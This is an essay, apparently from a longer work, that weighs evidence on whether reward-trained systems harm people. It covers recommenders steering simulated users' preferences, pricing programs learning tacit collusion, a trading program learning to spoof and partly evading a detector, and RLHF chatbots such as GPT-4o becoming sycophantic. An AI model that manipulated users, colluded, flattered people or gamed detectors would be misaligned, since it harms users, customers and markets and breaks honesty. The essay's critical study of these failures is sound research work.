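Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the charge its best-known form in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A program rewarded for clicks can get more of them by showing people what they already like. Russell argued that it can get even more by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. He thought people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the program would learn to make its users more extreme. He wrote as if this had already happened, with grave consequences for democracy.

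The argument requires that recommendations can change people and that the changed people click more. The extra clicks must also outweigh any that the program loses while it is changing them, and training has to count both. This last condition is a problem in YouTube's case, because the policy gets credit only for what happens within ten hours of a recommendation. It gains nothing from a change that leads to more clicks next month, although it could gain from a shift within a single evening.

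A simpler explanation for extreme videos in people's recommendations is that people already click on them. A bandit would recommend them for that reason alone, even if nobody's views ever changed. Finding a lot of extreme content on a site therefore doesn't show that Russell's mechanism is at work.

### Tampering with simulated users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) gives a definition that separates the two explanations. A policy exploits "user tampering" if the same training would have produced different recommendations had recommendations not affected what users want. A program that shows extreme videos only because they get clicks today would not meet this definition.

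Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a simple simulation in which tampering was possible. A program recommends 30 articles in a row to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Whenever the program shows partisans an article from the opposite side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 75%. They based this effect loosely on research in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan.

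A rough calculation shows why the program might tamper. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If ten right-wing articles, which get one click between them, were enough to push the user up to the cap, the remaining twenty left-wing articles would get 15, for a total of 16. With fewer than nine articles left after the ten, the program would get more clicks by showing users what they like from the start.

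The program learned a strategy of this kind. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist articles to identify the user's politics. It then showed left-wing users mainly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mainly left-wing ones after that. It did the reverse for right-wing users. Centrists couldn't be polarised in this world, so the program showed them what they liked.

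However, the tampering added little reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the program with a crude rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with the source that has done best, and the rule got similar rewards. They find this worrying because training kept arriving at the manipulative policy although a less manipulative one was almost as good. The result could also mean that the incentive to manipulate was weak even in an environment designed to contain it, and that training in a noisier environment might not find the manipulative policy at all.

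In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) compared a far-sighted recommender, trained with RL, with a short-sighted one. Their simulated users gradually adapt their tastes to what they expect to see, and in some regions of taste they choose less randomly, which makes them easier to please. The RL recommender steered users into one region and scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one. Judged by the users' initial tastes, the same choices scored −0.08 under RL and 1.99 under the short-sighted recommender.

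The short-sighted program moved users in the same direction, but less. This suggests that removing the long horizon would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Carroll and colleagues then trained an RL recommender that was penalised for moving users away from their original tastes or from those they would have developed with random recommendations. It scored 6.21 by the users' original tastes. Its engagement fell to 5.28, which is 30% below the unpenalised RL program and below even the short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

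These simulations show that ordinary RL methods can find and use a way to change people if one exists and increases reward within the training period. They leave open whether real people can be changed in this way. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a set-up in which RL would manipulate users, and that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice.

### Audits and experiments on YouTube

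With real users, we have to ask separately whether people were harmed, whether the ranking caused the harm, and whether RL was responsible for the ranking. Research on YouTube has mostly addressed the first two questions.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the earlier work. Ribeiro and colleagues followed nearly 6 million commenters and found that those who commented on milder fringe channels were more likely than others to later comment on "alt-right" ones. That is consistent with recommendations leading people to extremism, but also with people finding those channels on their own. Haroon and colleagues therefore used 100,000 automated accounts, and concluded that the recommender directed right-wing accounts to extreme videos, although the increase in extremity along a chain of recommendations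 was small.

Automated accounts don't choose videos as people do. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had theirs copy the viewing histories of real users and then follow the recommendations. When an account switched to moderate videos, the recommender soon stopped offering it extreme ones. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes one of the researchers as saying that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they typically do, suggesting that users' own choices were more radical than the recommendations.

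Browsing records suggest the same. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had found earlier that people often reached political videos through links on other websites. Annie Chen and colleagues recorded what a national sample watched and found that few people watched extremist channels, and that most who did already subscribed to them. The recommender might still have introduced them to those channels. In Paul's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, researchers warn that "even low levels of algorithmic amplification" could do damage across a user base as large as YouTube's.

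Viewing records don't show whether videos change people's opinions, so Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments on 8,883 people. In three of them, people watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of real recommendations. One group got balanced lists, with two videos on each side of the issue, and the other got slanted lists, with three videos on the same side as the video they had just watched and one on the opposite side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

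The slanted lists did change what people watched. Conservatives, for instance, chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than they did from balanced lists. But opinions hardly moved. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest significant shift was 0.05, among moderates who had started with a conservative video, and most comparisons showed no detectable change. The experiments were large enough to detect changes in opinion, because moderates' opinions did depend on which video they saw first. In the fourth experiment, some people watched videos that became steadily more extreme, which real YouTube recommendations did not do. Even so, the overall finding was that slanted recommendations have no detectable polarising effect in the short term.

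These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few slanted recommendations radicalise large numbers of people. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of viewing, or about effects on a small number of susceptible people, as Liu, Hu and colleagues acknowledge. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 in response to criticism, and nearly all the careful measurements came later, so we don't know how the RL system affected people's views in its first year. None of the experiments trained a policy to get engagement by changing people, which is what Russell was worried about.

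### Experiments on social media feeds

During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first instead of the usual algorithmic one. The experiment lasted three months and included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not change detectably. In the Niskanen Center interview *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, Guess discusses related experiments in which reducing reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources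 didn't change attitudes either.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching an algorithm off was the wrong test. In the summer of 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. Without X's help, the researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. This let them also study the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed.

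Among those people, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't. Those who switched were also more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president (41% against 33%) and gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime. Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching it off changed none of this. Neither switch had a significant effect on party loyalty or on dislike of the other party.

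The difference probably arose because the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, and less than half as many from news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, and a person who follows an account keeps seeing its posts after switching the algorithm off. If the same happened on Facebook, turning the algorithm off for three months would not have undone the effects of years of use. Alternatively, people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't measure. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but couldn't adjust for personality.

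So an algorithmic feed can change political opinions within weeks. People moved to the right on particular issues without becoming more hostile to the other side, which isn't what Russell predicted. Whether the change is harmful depends partly on what one thinks of the opinions.

A more targeted change did affect hostility. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 election campaign. Their browser extension used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or contempt for democratic norms. For a week, it moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. *Science* published the study in 2025 under a new title.

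People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each shift is as large as the change in American attitudes over three years or a little more. Anger and sadness changed too, but only while people were using the feed. In comments for Science Media Centre Spain, an outside expert cautioned that the participants already had very political feeds and that the campaign was at its most heated. The participants also knew they were in a study, although most noticed no change in their feeds.

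In the same experiment, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Removing the hostile posts also had no significant effect on how much people used X. If these results hold generally, training a program on engagement would tend to make it promote political posts, but would do little to make it favor hostile ones over moderate ones.

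### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

The best-documented case of a harmful ranking reward comes from Facebook, though nobody has shown that RL was involved. In January 2018 the company began ranking its feed to encourage what it called "meaningful social interactions". Staff assigned 1 point to a like, 5 to an emoji reaction and 30 to a substantial comment, according to internal documents the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021. Software predicted how a given user would react to each post and ranked posts by the points for those predicted reactions.

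Angry arguments produce many comments. Facebook's researchers warned that the new ranking was rewarding outrage, and political parties in Europe told the company that they had switched to more negative posts because those now reached more people. In 2020 the company cut the value of the angry emoji to zero. The *Washington Post* reported from the same collection of documents that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and that their activity didn't fall.

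Part of the harm went away when the company changed what it rewarded, and evidence of this kind is missing for YouTube. It supports the idea that a measurable stand-in for what people want can do damage on a large scale. But staff designed the faulty incentive by setting the points by hand, and on the public evidence the software learned only to predict reactions.

### How much of this is due to RL?

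Platforms rarely say which parts of a feed use RL. YouTube's system is confirmed to use it, and researchers at the Chinese video app Kuaishou have published live results from their own RL recommenders. The code that X released in March 2023 ranked posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, much as Facebook did. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment on X a few months later, so the best field evidence that a feed's own algorithm changes political opinions comes from a feed not known to use RL.

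Someone who blames RL could reply that the difference is small, because a company that ranks posts by predicted clicks, records the clicks and trains the next version on them has built something close to a bandit. That is fair for clickbait and outrage, since rewarding immediate reactions is enough to promote them. It doesn't help Russell's argument, which depends on a program that accepts fewer clicks now to make its users more predictable later.

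We know that RL trained YouTube's policy and that the policy affected people outside the laboratory, but we don't know whether it harmed them. So we can't count it as a failure or a clean success. The company has published figures on how long people watched, but not on how watching affected them. YouTube could find out by running two versions of the recommender for several months, one with the long reward window and one with only the immediate reward, and asking both groups of users about their views and whether they regretted the time they had spent.

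## Pricing and trading programs from 2017 onwards: collusion and manipulation

A pricing program learns from a market in which competing programs may also be learning. Its reward is profit, which it can often raise at customers' expense. When Alibaba's simulated bidding programs shared a reward, they raised it at the platform's expense. Economists have studied whether sellers' programs could similarly gain at shoppers' expense when each program works only for its own firm.

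Two shops that both keep their prices high earn more than two shops that compete. Either could earn more for a while by undercutting the other, so high prices last only if undercutting is punished. Economists call it collusion when the prospect of punishment keeps prices above the competitive level, and tacit collusion when the sellers do this without communicating. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so tacit collusion is usually legal.

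### Two programs in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two programs set the prices of two competing products, each of which costs 1 to make. In every period both programs pick one of 15 prices. A standard formula then divides the shoppers between the two products and buying nothing, so that seller 1 gets the share

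$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

and earns a profit of $(p_1 - 1)\,q_1$. The programs start with no knowledge of this formula. They see the two prices from the previous period and their own profit.

If each seller charges whatever is best for it given the other's price, both end up at about 1.47 and earn 0.22 per potential shopper. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.34 on each. Calvano and colleagues measure where the programs end up between these two benchmarks with the profit gain,

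$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the programs' average profit, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. Full competition gives 0 and full monopoly gives 1.

The programs use Q-learning, one of the oldest RL methods. Each keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for charging price $a$ after the pair of prices $s$, which makes 3,375 entries. An entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price now and the best available prices afterwards. After every period the program updates the one entry it has just used:

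$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the program just earned, $s'$ is the new pair of prices, and $\delta$ is the discount factor, set at 0.95. The learning rate $\alpha$, 0.15 in the main example, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. At first the programs choose prices at random. Over time, they increasingly choose the price with the highest entry.

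In many runs, both programs settled on a price of about 1.78. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program (A) to cut its price for a single period and watched how the other (B) responded. The prices below come from their results for a cut to 1.58, and the profits follow from the formula.

| Period | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 | 0.323 |
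| A cuts its price | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.355 | 0.214 |
| B responds | 1.55 | 1.54 | 0.249 | 0.255 |

Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. A gains 0.032 in the first period and loses more than twice as much in the next. Over the whole episode, cutting its price this way lowered a program's discounted profits by 3% to 4%.

The update rule turns this experience into a reason not to cut. Staying at 1.78 forever is worth $0.323/(1-0.95) = 6.46$. Suppose A's entry for cutting also starts at 6.46, and that the best entry for the new pair of prices is 6.20, since A is about to face low prices. After one try, the entry for cutting becomes

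$$0.85 \times 6.46 + 0.15 \times (0.355 + 0.95 \times 6.20) = 6.43$$

This is below 6.46, so A goes back to 1.78. If A kept trying the cut, the entry would fall to about 6.25. With $\delta = 0$, A would compare only the immediate profits, 0.355 from cutting and 0.323 from not cutting, and would always cut.

Nobody programmed B to punish A. B's low price is its best reply to what A does after a cut, and A's low price is its best reply to B, because the two programs' tables developed together. After small cuts, both programs drop their prices below the level of the original cut before they recover, which a system merely drifting back to its resting point wouldn't do.

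Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the rate at which the programs set fewer prices at random over time. The profit gain was between 70% and 90% in all of them. In their main example, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

### Strategy or poor learning?

Programs can also charge high prices because they haven't learned to compete. Assad, Calvano and colleagues take this possibility seriously in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), because it would make the results much less worrying. A better program, or an alert human, would notice that a slightly lower price wins most of the customers, and the high prices would soon disappear.

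As early as 2008, Waltman and Kaymak reported that Q-learning programs in a simulated market produced less than the competitive amount, which raises prices. But programs without memory produced even less than programs with it. A program that can't remember a rival's price cut can't punish it, so the low output of the programs without memory must have been a mistake.

Even bandits can make this mistake. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) cites work by Hansen and colleagues in which bandits reached high prices because their experiments happened to coincide. The same thing could happen in the market above. If one seller alone raises its price from 1.47 to 1.78, its profit falls from 0.22 to 0.16, but if its competitor happens to try 1.78 in the same period, its profit rises to 0.32. A bandit that ignores its competitor attributes the whole gain to its own price, and may never learn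 that undercutting is profitable.

Calvano and colleagues give three replies to the objection. First, their programs priced nearly competitively when punishment couldn't work, because they had no memory or gave little weight to future profit. At a discount factor of 0.35 the profit gain fell to 16%, and the spacing of the 15 prices could by itself account for a gain of about 12%. Second, once trained, the programs lost only about 0.2% of their profit by not playing the best reply to each other, so a cleverer opponent would have had little to exploit. Third, the programs punished price cuts at every combination of settings.

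This is convincing evidence that the programs in *this* market had learned something more than a mistake, but it has some complications. In the main example, both programs were playing a best reply in only about half the runs, although most of the others came close. The profit gain also rose slightly when the discount factor fell below 0.35, although in theory it should have kept falling. Calvano and colleagues attribute the rise to a side effect on learning. And when a third seller entered and left the market at random, punishments became so mild that undercutting was often profitable. The profit gain was still nearly 60%, so prices stayed high even though the punishments that were supposed to explain them had become much weaker.

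Slow learning is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to real shops. With settings in the middle of their range, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to converge. That is about 19 months at one price change a minute, or over 2,300 years at one a day, as on Tmall. The programs started raising prices long before they converged, and newer RL methods learn faster because they adjust many related estimates at once. But a firm would still lose a lot of money if it set prices at random for even a small part of that time.

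A firm could first train its program in a simulation, where a run takes seconds, but the program would then meet competitors it hadn't trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired up trained programs that had never met, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered almost to its old level within a tenth of the original training time. Eschenbaum and colleagues, whom Werner cites, also showed that pricing programs can adapt too closely to the competitor they trained against.

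### Comparison with human sellers

People also collude tacitly, so it matters whether programs are any worse. Werner built a simpler market for both people and programs. Sixty simulated customers each bought one unit from the cheapest seller, at any whole-number price up to 4. The competitive price was 1 and the monopoly price 4. He recruited 313 people, who each played three games against changing opponents. Each game had a 5% chance of ending after every round.

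With two sellers, programs charged 3.97 on average, while people charged 2.14 in their first game and 2.84 in their third. With three sellers, programs averaged 2.26, and people's prices rose from 1.57 to 2.40, catching up with the programs.

The program Werner chose to play against people charged 4 if everyone had charged 4 or everyone had charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise it charged 1. It therefore punished any departure from the high price, and returned to that price only after everyone had charged 1. Pairs of one program and one person charged about as much as pairs of people. Groups of one program and two people charged less than groups of three people (1.32 against 1.86, a difference on the edge of statistical significance), probably because people often set off the punishment and rarely ended it by all charging 1 in the same round.

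Programs don't raise prices in every market. The result for two sellers is strong, and Werner reports that it holds for other settings of the learning program. But he picked his main settings because they scored best on a measure that combined high profits with being hard to exploit. With two sellers, random pricing faded so slowly under those settings that the programs would still have chosen 37% of their prices at random after 100 million periods. A shop that changed its price every second would take more than three years to reach that point. With three sellers, more than half the programs across the whole range of settings learned to charge the competitive price.

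### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) compares stations with and without the software, using the detailed price data that Germany publishes.

The researchers couldn't observe which stations had the pricing software, so they looked for sudden changes in three things: how many times a day a station changed its price, how large those price changes were, and how quickly it responded to a competitor. They counted a station as having adopted the software if at least two of these changed abruptly within eight weeks. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017, just after the software arrived.

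Stations that adopt new software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues relied on decisions by the brands' head offices, which can make adoption cheaper for all their stations at once. They estimated these decisions from the share of each brand's stations that had adopted the software.

On this basis, adoption raised a station's margin over the wholesale price by 0.7 cents a litre, or about 9%. Stations with no competitor in their postcode showed no significant change. That is informative, because software that merely predicted demand better should have helped them too. The clearest result comes from places with exactly two stations:

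| Stations using the software | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both | Up 2.2 cents a litre, about 28% |

Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs. Assad and colleagues took this delay as a sign that the programs were gradually learning to collude, as in the simulations.

The delay is weaker evidence for that explanation than it seems. Even a station that changed its price every ten minutes, day and night, would go through only about 53,000 pricing periods in a year, and the simulated programs took 16 times as many to converge. The real programs could have learned faster because the vendor first trained them on past data, but then the match with the simulations would no longer support any particular explanation. Managers might also have spent a year adjusting the software, or been slow to trust it.

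Pricing software can raise margins without learning. If two stations' software follows a fixed rule of matching any price cut within minutes, neither station gains much by cutting. Several brands also bought from the same supplier, so their prices could have moved together because they used the same program. A head office that introduced the software might also have changed its pricing policy at the same time, and the method's estimate of the software's effect would then include the effect of the new policy.

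The size of the effect is also uncertain. When Assad and colleagues predicted adoption from the quality of local broadband instead of from the brands' decisions, their estimates had the same sign but were about five times larger. This difference suggests that at least one of the two methods is measuring something besides the effect of the software.

Nobody outside the industry has examined the programs. One supplier, a2i Systems, advertised "learning algorithms", and its product used neural networks and fed new sales back into the system. Werner describes this software as relying on existing data sets rather than learning by trial and error in the market. Whether the stations used RL is therefore *unknown*. The effect on drivers is probable, but we can't trace it to a reward without knowing how the policy was trained, so the petrol stations don't count as a case for the claim.

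### Competition cases over pricing software

Courts and regulators have looked at pricing software more often in recent years, but the best-known American cases do not depend on RL.

In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that the software used private lease data from competing landlords to recommend rents to all of them. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a settlement that restricts its use of such data. The complaint would have been much the same if a person had calculated the rents in a spreadsheet, and nothing in it shows that RealPage trained the software with RL.

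In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued several Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software. A US appeals court ruled against the guests in August 2025, finding that the hotels' separate decisions to license the same software did not in themselves restrain competition. It is unknown whether the software used RL.

The conduct alleged in the US Federal Trade Commission's 2023 complaint against Amazon is closer to the behaviour in the simulations. The complaint describes a program called Project Nessie, which allegedly predicted where other online shops would follow a price rise, and raised Amazon's prices there. The commission says this earned Amazon more than a billion dollars. Amazon says it dropped the project years ago because it didn't work as intended. According to the public description, people devised the strategy and used the software to predict where it would succeed,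 and such prediction doesn't require RL.

Learned collusion could happen without leading to a case like these. If two programs learned to keep prices high without any contact between their owners, there would be no agreement to prosecute, and the owners would have no reason to complain.

On the other hand, a program is easier to examine than a manager. Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities could demand a copy of a firm's pricing software and run it in a simulated version of its market. They could then cut a rival's price, as in the experiment above, and see directly whether the firm's program had learned to punish price cuts.

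### How a trading program can learn to manipulate a market

Manipulation needs only one learning program, so it avoids the difficulty of getting two to coordinate. Traders in an electronic market can see the order book, a list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. A spoofer places large orders that it intends to cancel, to make other traders overestimate demand. Spoofing is illegal in the United States, where the futures regulator resolved 16 cases in 2020. The largest was a $920 million settlement with J.P. Morgan over orders placed by human traders.

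Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested whether a program might learn to spoof by itself. He simulated a stock market with about a thousand traders, including ten fast ones that predicted prices from the order book, and added a Q-learning program. Its reward was the profit or loss each time it sold its shares, minus a small fee for each message to the exchange.

The program can learn to spoof even though that reward has no term for spoofing. Suppose that, while still choosing at random, it owns some shares and places a large order to buy more at slightly below the current price. The fast traders see the order, expect the price to rise and bid it up. The program then sells its shares at a good price and receives a large reward, which raises its estimate of the value of selling in that situation. The next time it places such an order, the update adds some of this value to its estimate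 for placing the order. Cancelling the order afterwards also helps its reward, because if another trader accepts the order, the program is stuck with shares bought at an inflated price.

The trained program earned between about 24,000 and 121,000 dollars a day, depending on the size of its orders. A restricted version, which could only buy, sell or do nothing, earned about 400 dollars a day. Byrd had also trained a program to recognise spoofing on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave the first program an average score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for a trader he had programmed to spoof and 0 for one programmed to be honest.

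Byrd made spoofing easy for the program to find. He had checked in advance that it was profitable in his market, and one of the program's available actions was to cancel an old order and place a new one near the current price, which is a large part of spoofing. The simulated fast traders kept responding to the trick, whereas real ones might learn to ignore it. US law also defines spoofing by the *intention* to cancel, and it isn't clear how that would apply to a table of estimates.

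Byrd then changed the reward, multiplying the profit from each sale by one minus the spoofing score. The new program's spoofing score was only 0.07, so the behaviour depended on the reward. But the program still earned about 20,000 dollars a day, around forty times as much as honest trading, and the fast traders still lost about fifty times as much as they did to the honest program. Byrd presents this as profit without spoofing. The program could also have found a form of manipulation that the detector didn't recognise, and he acknowledges that the method only works for behaviour the detector can identify.

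### Moving the price by trading

A trader can also manipulate a price with real purchases and sales. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, published in July, simulated a market in which small orders move the price almost as much as large ones. An order of size $v$ shifts the price permanently by

$$f(v) = 0.0001 \times |v|^{0.1}$$

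upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. An order ten times as large therefore moves the price only 26% further. In addition, the trader pays a temporary cost, which grows in proportion to the size of the order.

This makes it profitable to buy a little at a time and then sell everything at once. Suppose a trader buys 0.07 units in each of 20 steps, pushing the price up a little each time. The trader pays an average of 0.00075 above the starting price, but sells all 1.4 units in the last step at 0.0011 above it, after costs. The profit comes entirely from the trader's own effect on the price.

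Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a deep RL program on 500 simulated trading sessions. Its only inputs were the time, its holdings and the price. It learned to buy in the first 20 steps and sell in the last, and made a small but statistically significant profit in calm markets. With moderately calm prices, it did better than a conventional method that started from the correct formula but lost money because it estimated the formula's parameters poorly from the same amount of data.

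The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The rules forced the program to sell everything in the last step, which supplied half of the strategy. The reward, as printed in the paper, also adds the price of each purchase instead of subtracting it, so it rewarded buying from the start. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the program sold first instead. The mirror-image strategy is equally profitable in their model, so manipulation doesn't depend on the direction, but it is hard to say that the program discovered the pattern on its own.

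More importantly, the program made no significant profit at the highest of the three volatility levels tested, which was taken from real Microsoft share prices. In the simulation, even a trader who knew the formula perfectly couldn't profit reliably at that level, because ordinary price movements hid the opportunity.

### What is known about live markets

Very little is public about RL in live trading, and trading firms have good reason to keep their methods secret. J.P. Morgan was an early user. Tsaknaki and colleagues say that RL is widely used in the industry to decide how to carry out large orders, but the examples they give are research papers. No program is publicly known to have learned to spoof on a real exchange. However, the evidence of spoofing is a pattern of orders, so an exchange could catch such a program without finding out that it had learned the behavior.

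We know a little more about pricing. The Shanghai hotels and Tmall are confirmed users of RL, but their published results don't show what competitors charged. Werner cites a survey in which 27% of the pricing tools that independent suppliers sell to online merchants were advertised as self-learning. Suppliers have an incentive to exaggerate, though, and "self-learning" is too vague a term to show that a tool uses RL.

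The simulations show that a program rewarded only for profit can learn to collude or manipulate, and the petrol study makes it likely that pricing software has raised prices somewhere. But nobody has yet shown that RL has done so in a real market, and the two findings together don't confirm it, because the petrol stations' software may have worked quite differently from the simulated programs.

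## Chatbots tuned on human ratings, 2022 to 2026: flattery as a product failure

Chatbot makers say openly that they use RL, whereas it was hard to establish whether any pricing software did. OpenAI has published an account of a failure that it blames partly on the reward. The method they use, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), replaces a hand-written score with a model of what people prefer. It is a large-scale version of the remedy Clark and Amodei suggested for the circling boat.

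### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate those examples.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of a large set of prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and produces a score $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two answers predicts how often people prefer one to the other:

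$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

A gap of 1 point means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

In the third step, the language model becomes the policy. It receives a prompt and writes one answer, the reward model scores that answer, and the episode ends. This makes the task a bandit problem, so nothing the user does afterwards affects the reward. Each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

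The reward model is a reliable guide only to answers like those the contractors ranked. A policy that moves far from them may find answers that score well and are bad. OpenAI therefore added a penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\pi_0$, and trained the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$E\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E\left[\log \pi(x')\right]$$

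The fraction compares how likely the new and old models are to give the answer, and $\beta$ sets how heavily a difference is penalized. The last term rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text $x'$, because earlier versions had become worse at some standard language tasks.

Without that last term, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. In an invented example, a user states a mistaken belief. The starting model corrects the user 80% of the time and agrees 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 1 point higher. With $\beta = 1$, agreement rises to 40%. With $\beta = 0.25$, it rises to 93%, although only 73% of raters preferred it. A weak penalty can therefore turn a moderate preference among raters into nearly constant agreement.

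The company normally releases the trained chatbot as a fixed policy, so the chatbot starts to influence the public after the learning has stopped, and any fault reaches everyone who uses the new version. Companies also use users' ratings to train later versions, so over a series of releases the process starts to resemble online learning with long gaps between updates.

### When ratings favour agreement

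Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when RLHF makes it worse. If training changes the model only a little, the model agrees with false beliefs more often when agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. With stronger training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough to cause the increase, because training weights answers by the exponential of their scores. RLHF can't amplify agreement with a false belief if the starting model never agrees with it.

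To measure how common the problem is, the researchers used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that gave in to the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Giving in scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several candidate answers made giving in more common, and the effect grew with the number of candidates, while on the other prompts the same procedure made giving in less common.

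The reward favoured the truth more often than not, so human ratings don't push a model towards flattery on every prompt. But they still do so on too many prompts for a product that people use for advice.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since someone with a mistaken belief will probably like an answer that agrees with it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, a user's thumbs-up is a riskier reward than a contractor's ranking, because users rate answers to their own questions.

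Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 1 point would bring agreement back to 20%. As with the spoofing detector in Byrd's simulated stock market, the penalty only works for behaviour that the detector recognises, and people often imply a belief without stating it, which makes it harder to detect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

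In the spring of 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, most of them with GPT-4o. OpenAI had issued five major updates to the model in about a year, all focused on its personality and helpfulness. An update in late April made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI published a short explanation within days, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

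The update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI already trained the model on rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, so adding another reduced the weight of the others.

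Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who got the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Experienced staff also chatted with the model, as they do with each new one. Some worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well.

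The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. These reflect much the same approval that the new reward was meant to raise, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well on both the test and the reward.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the rollout |
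| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
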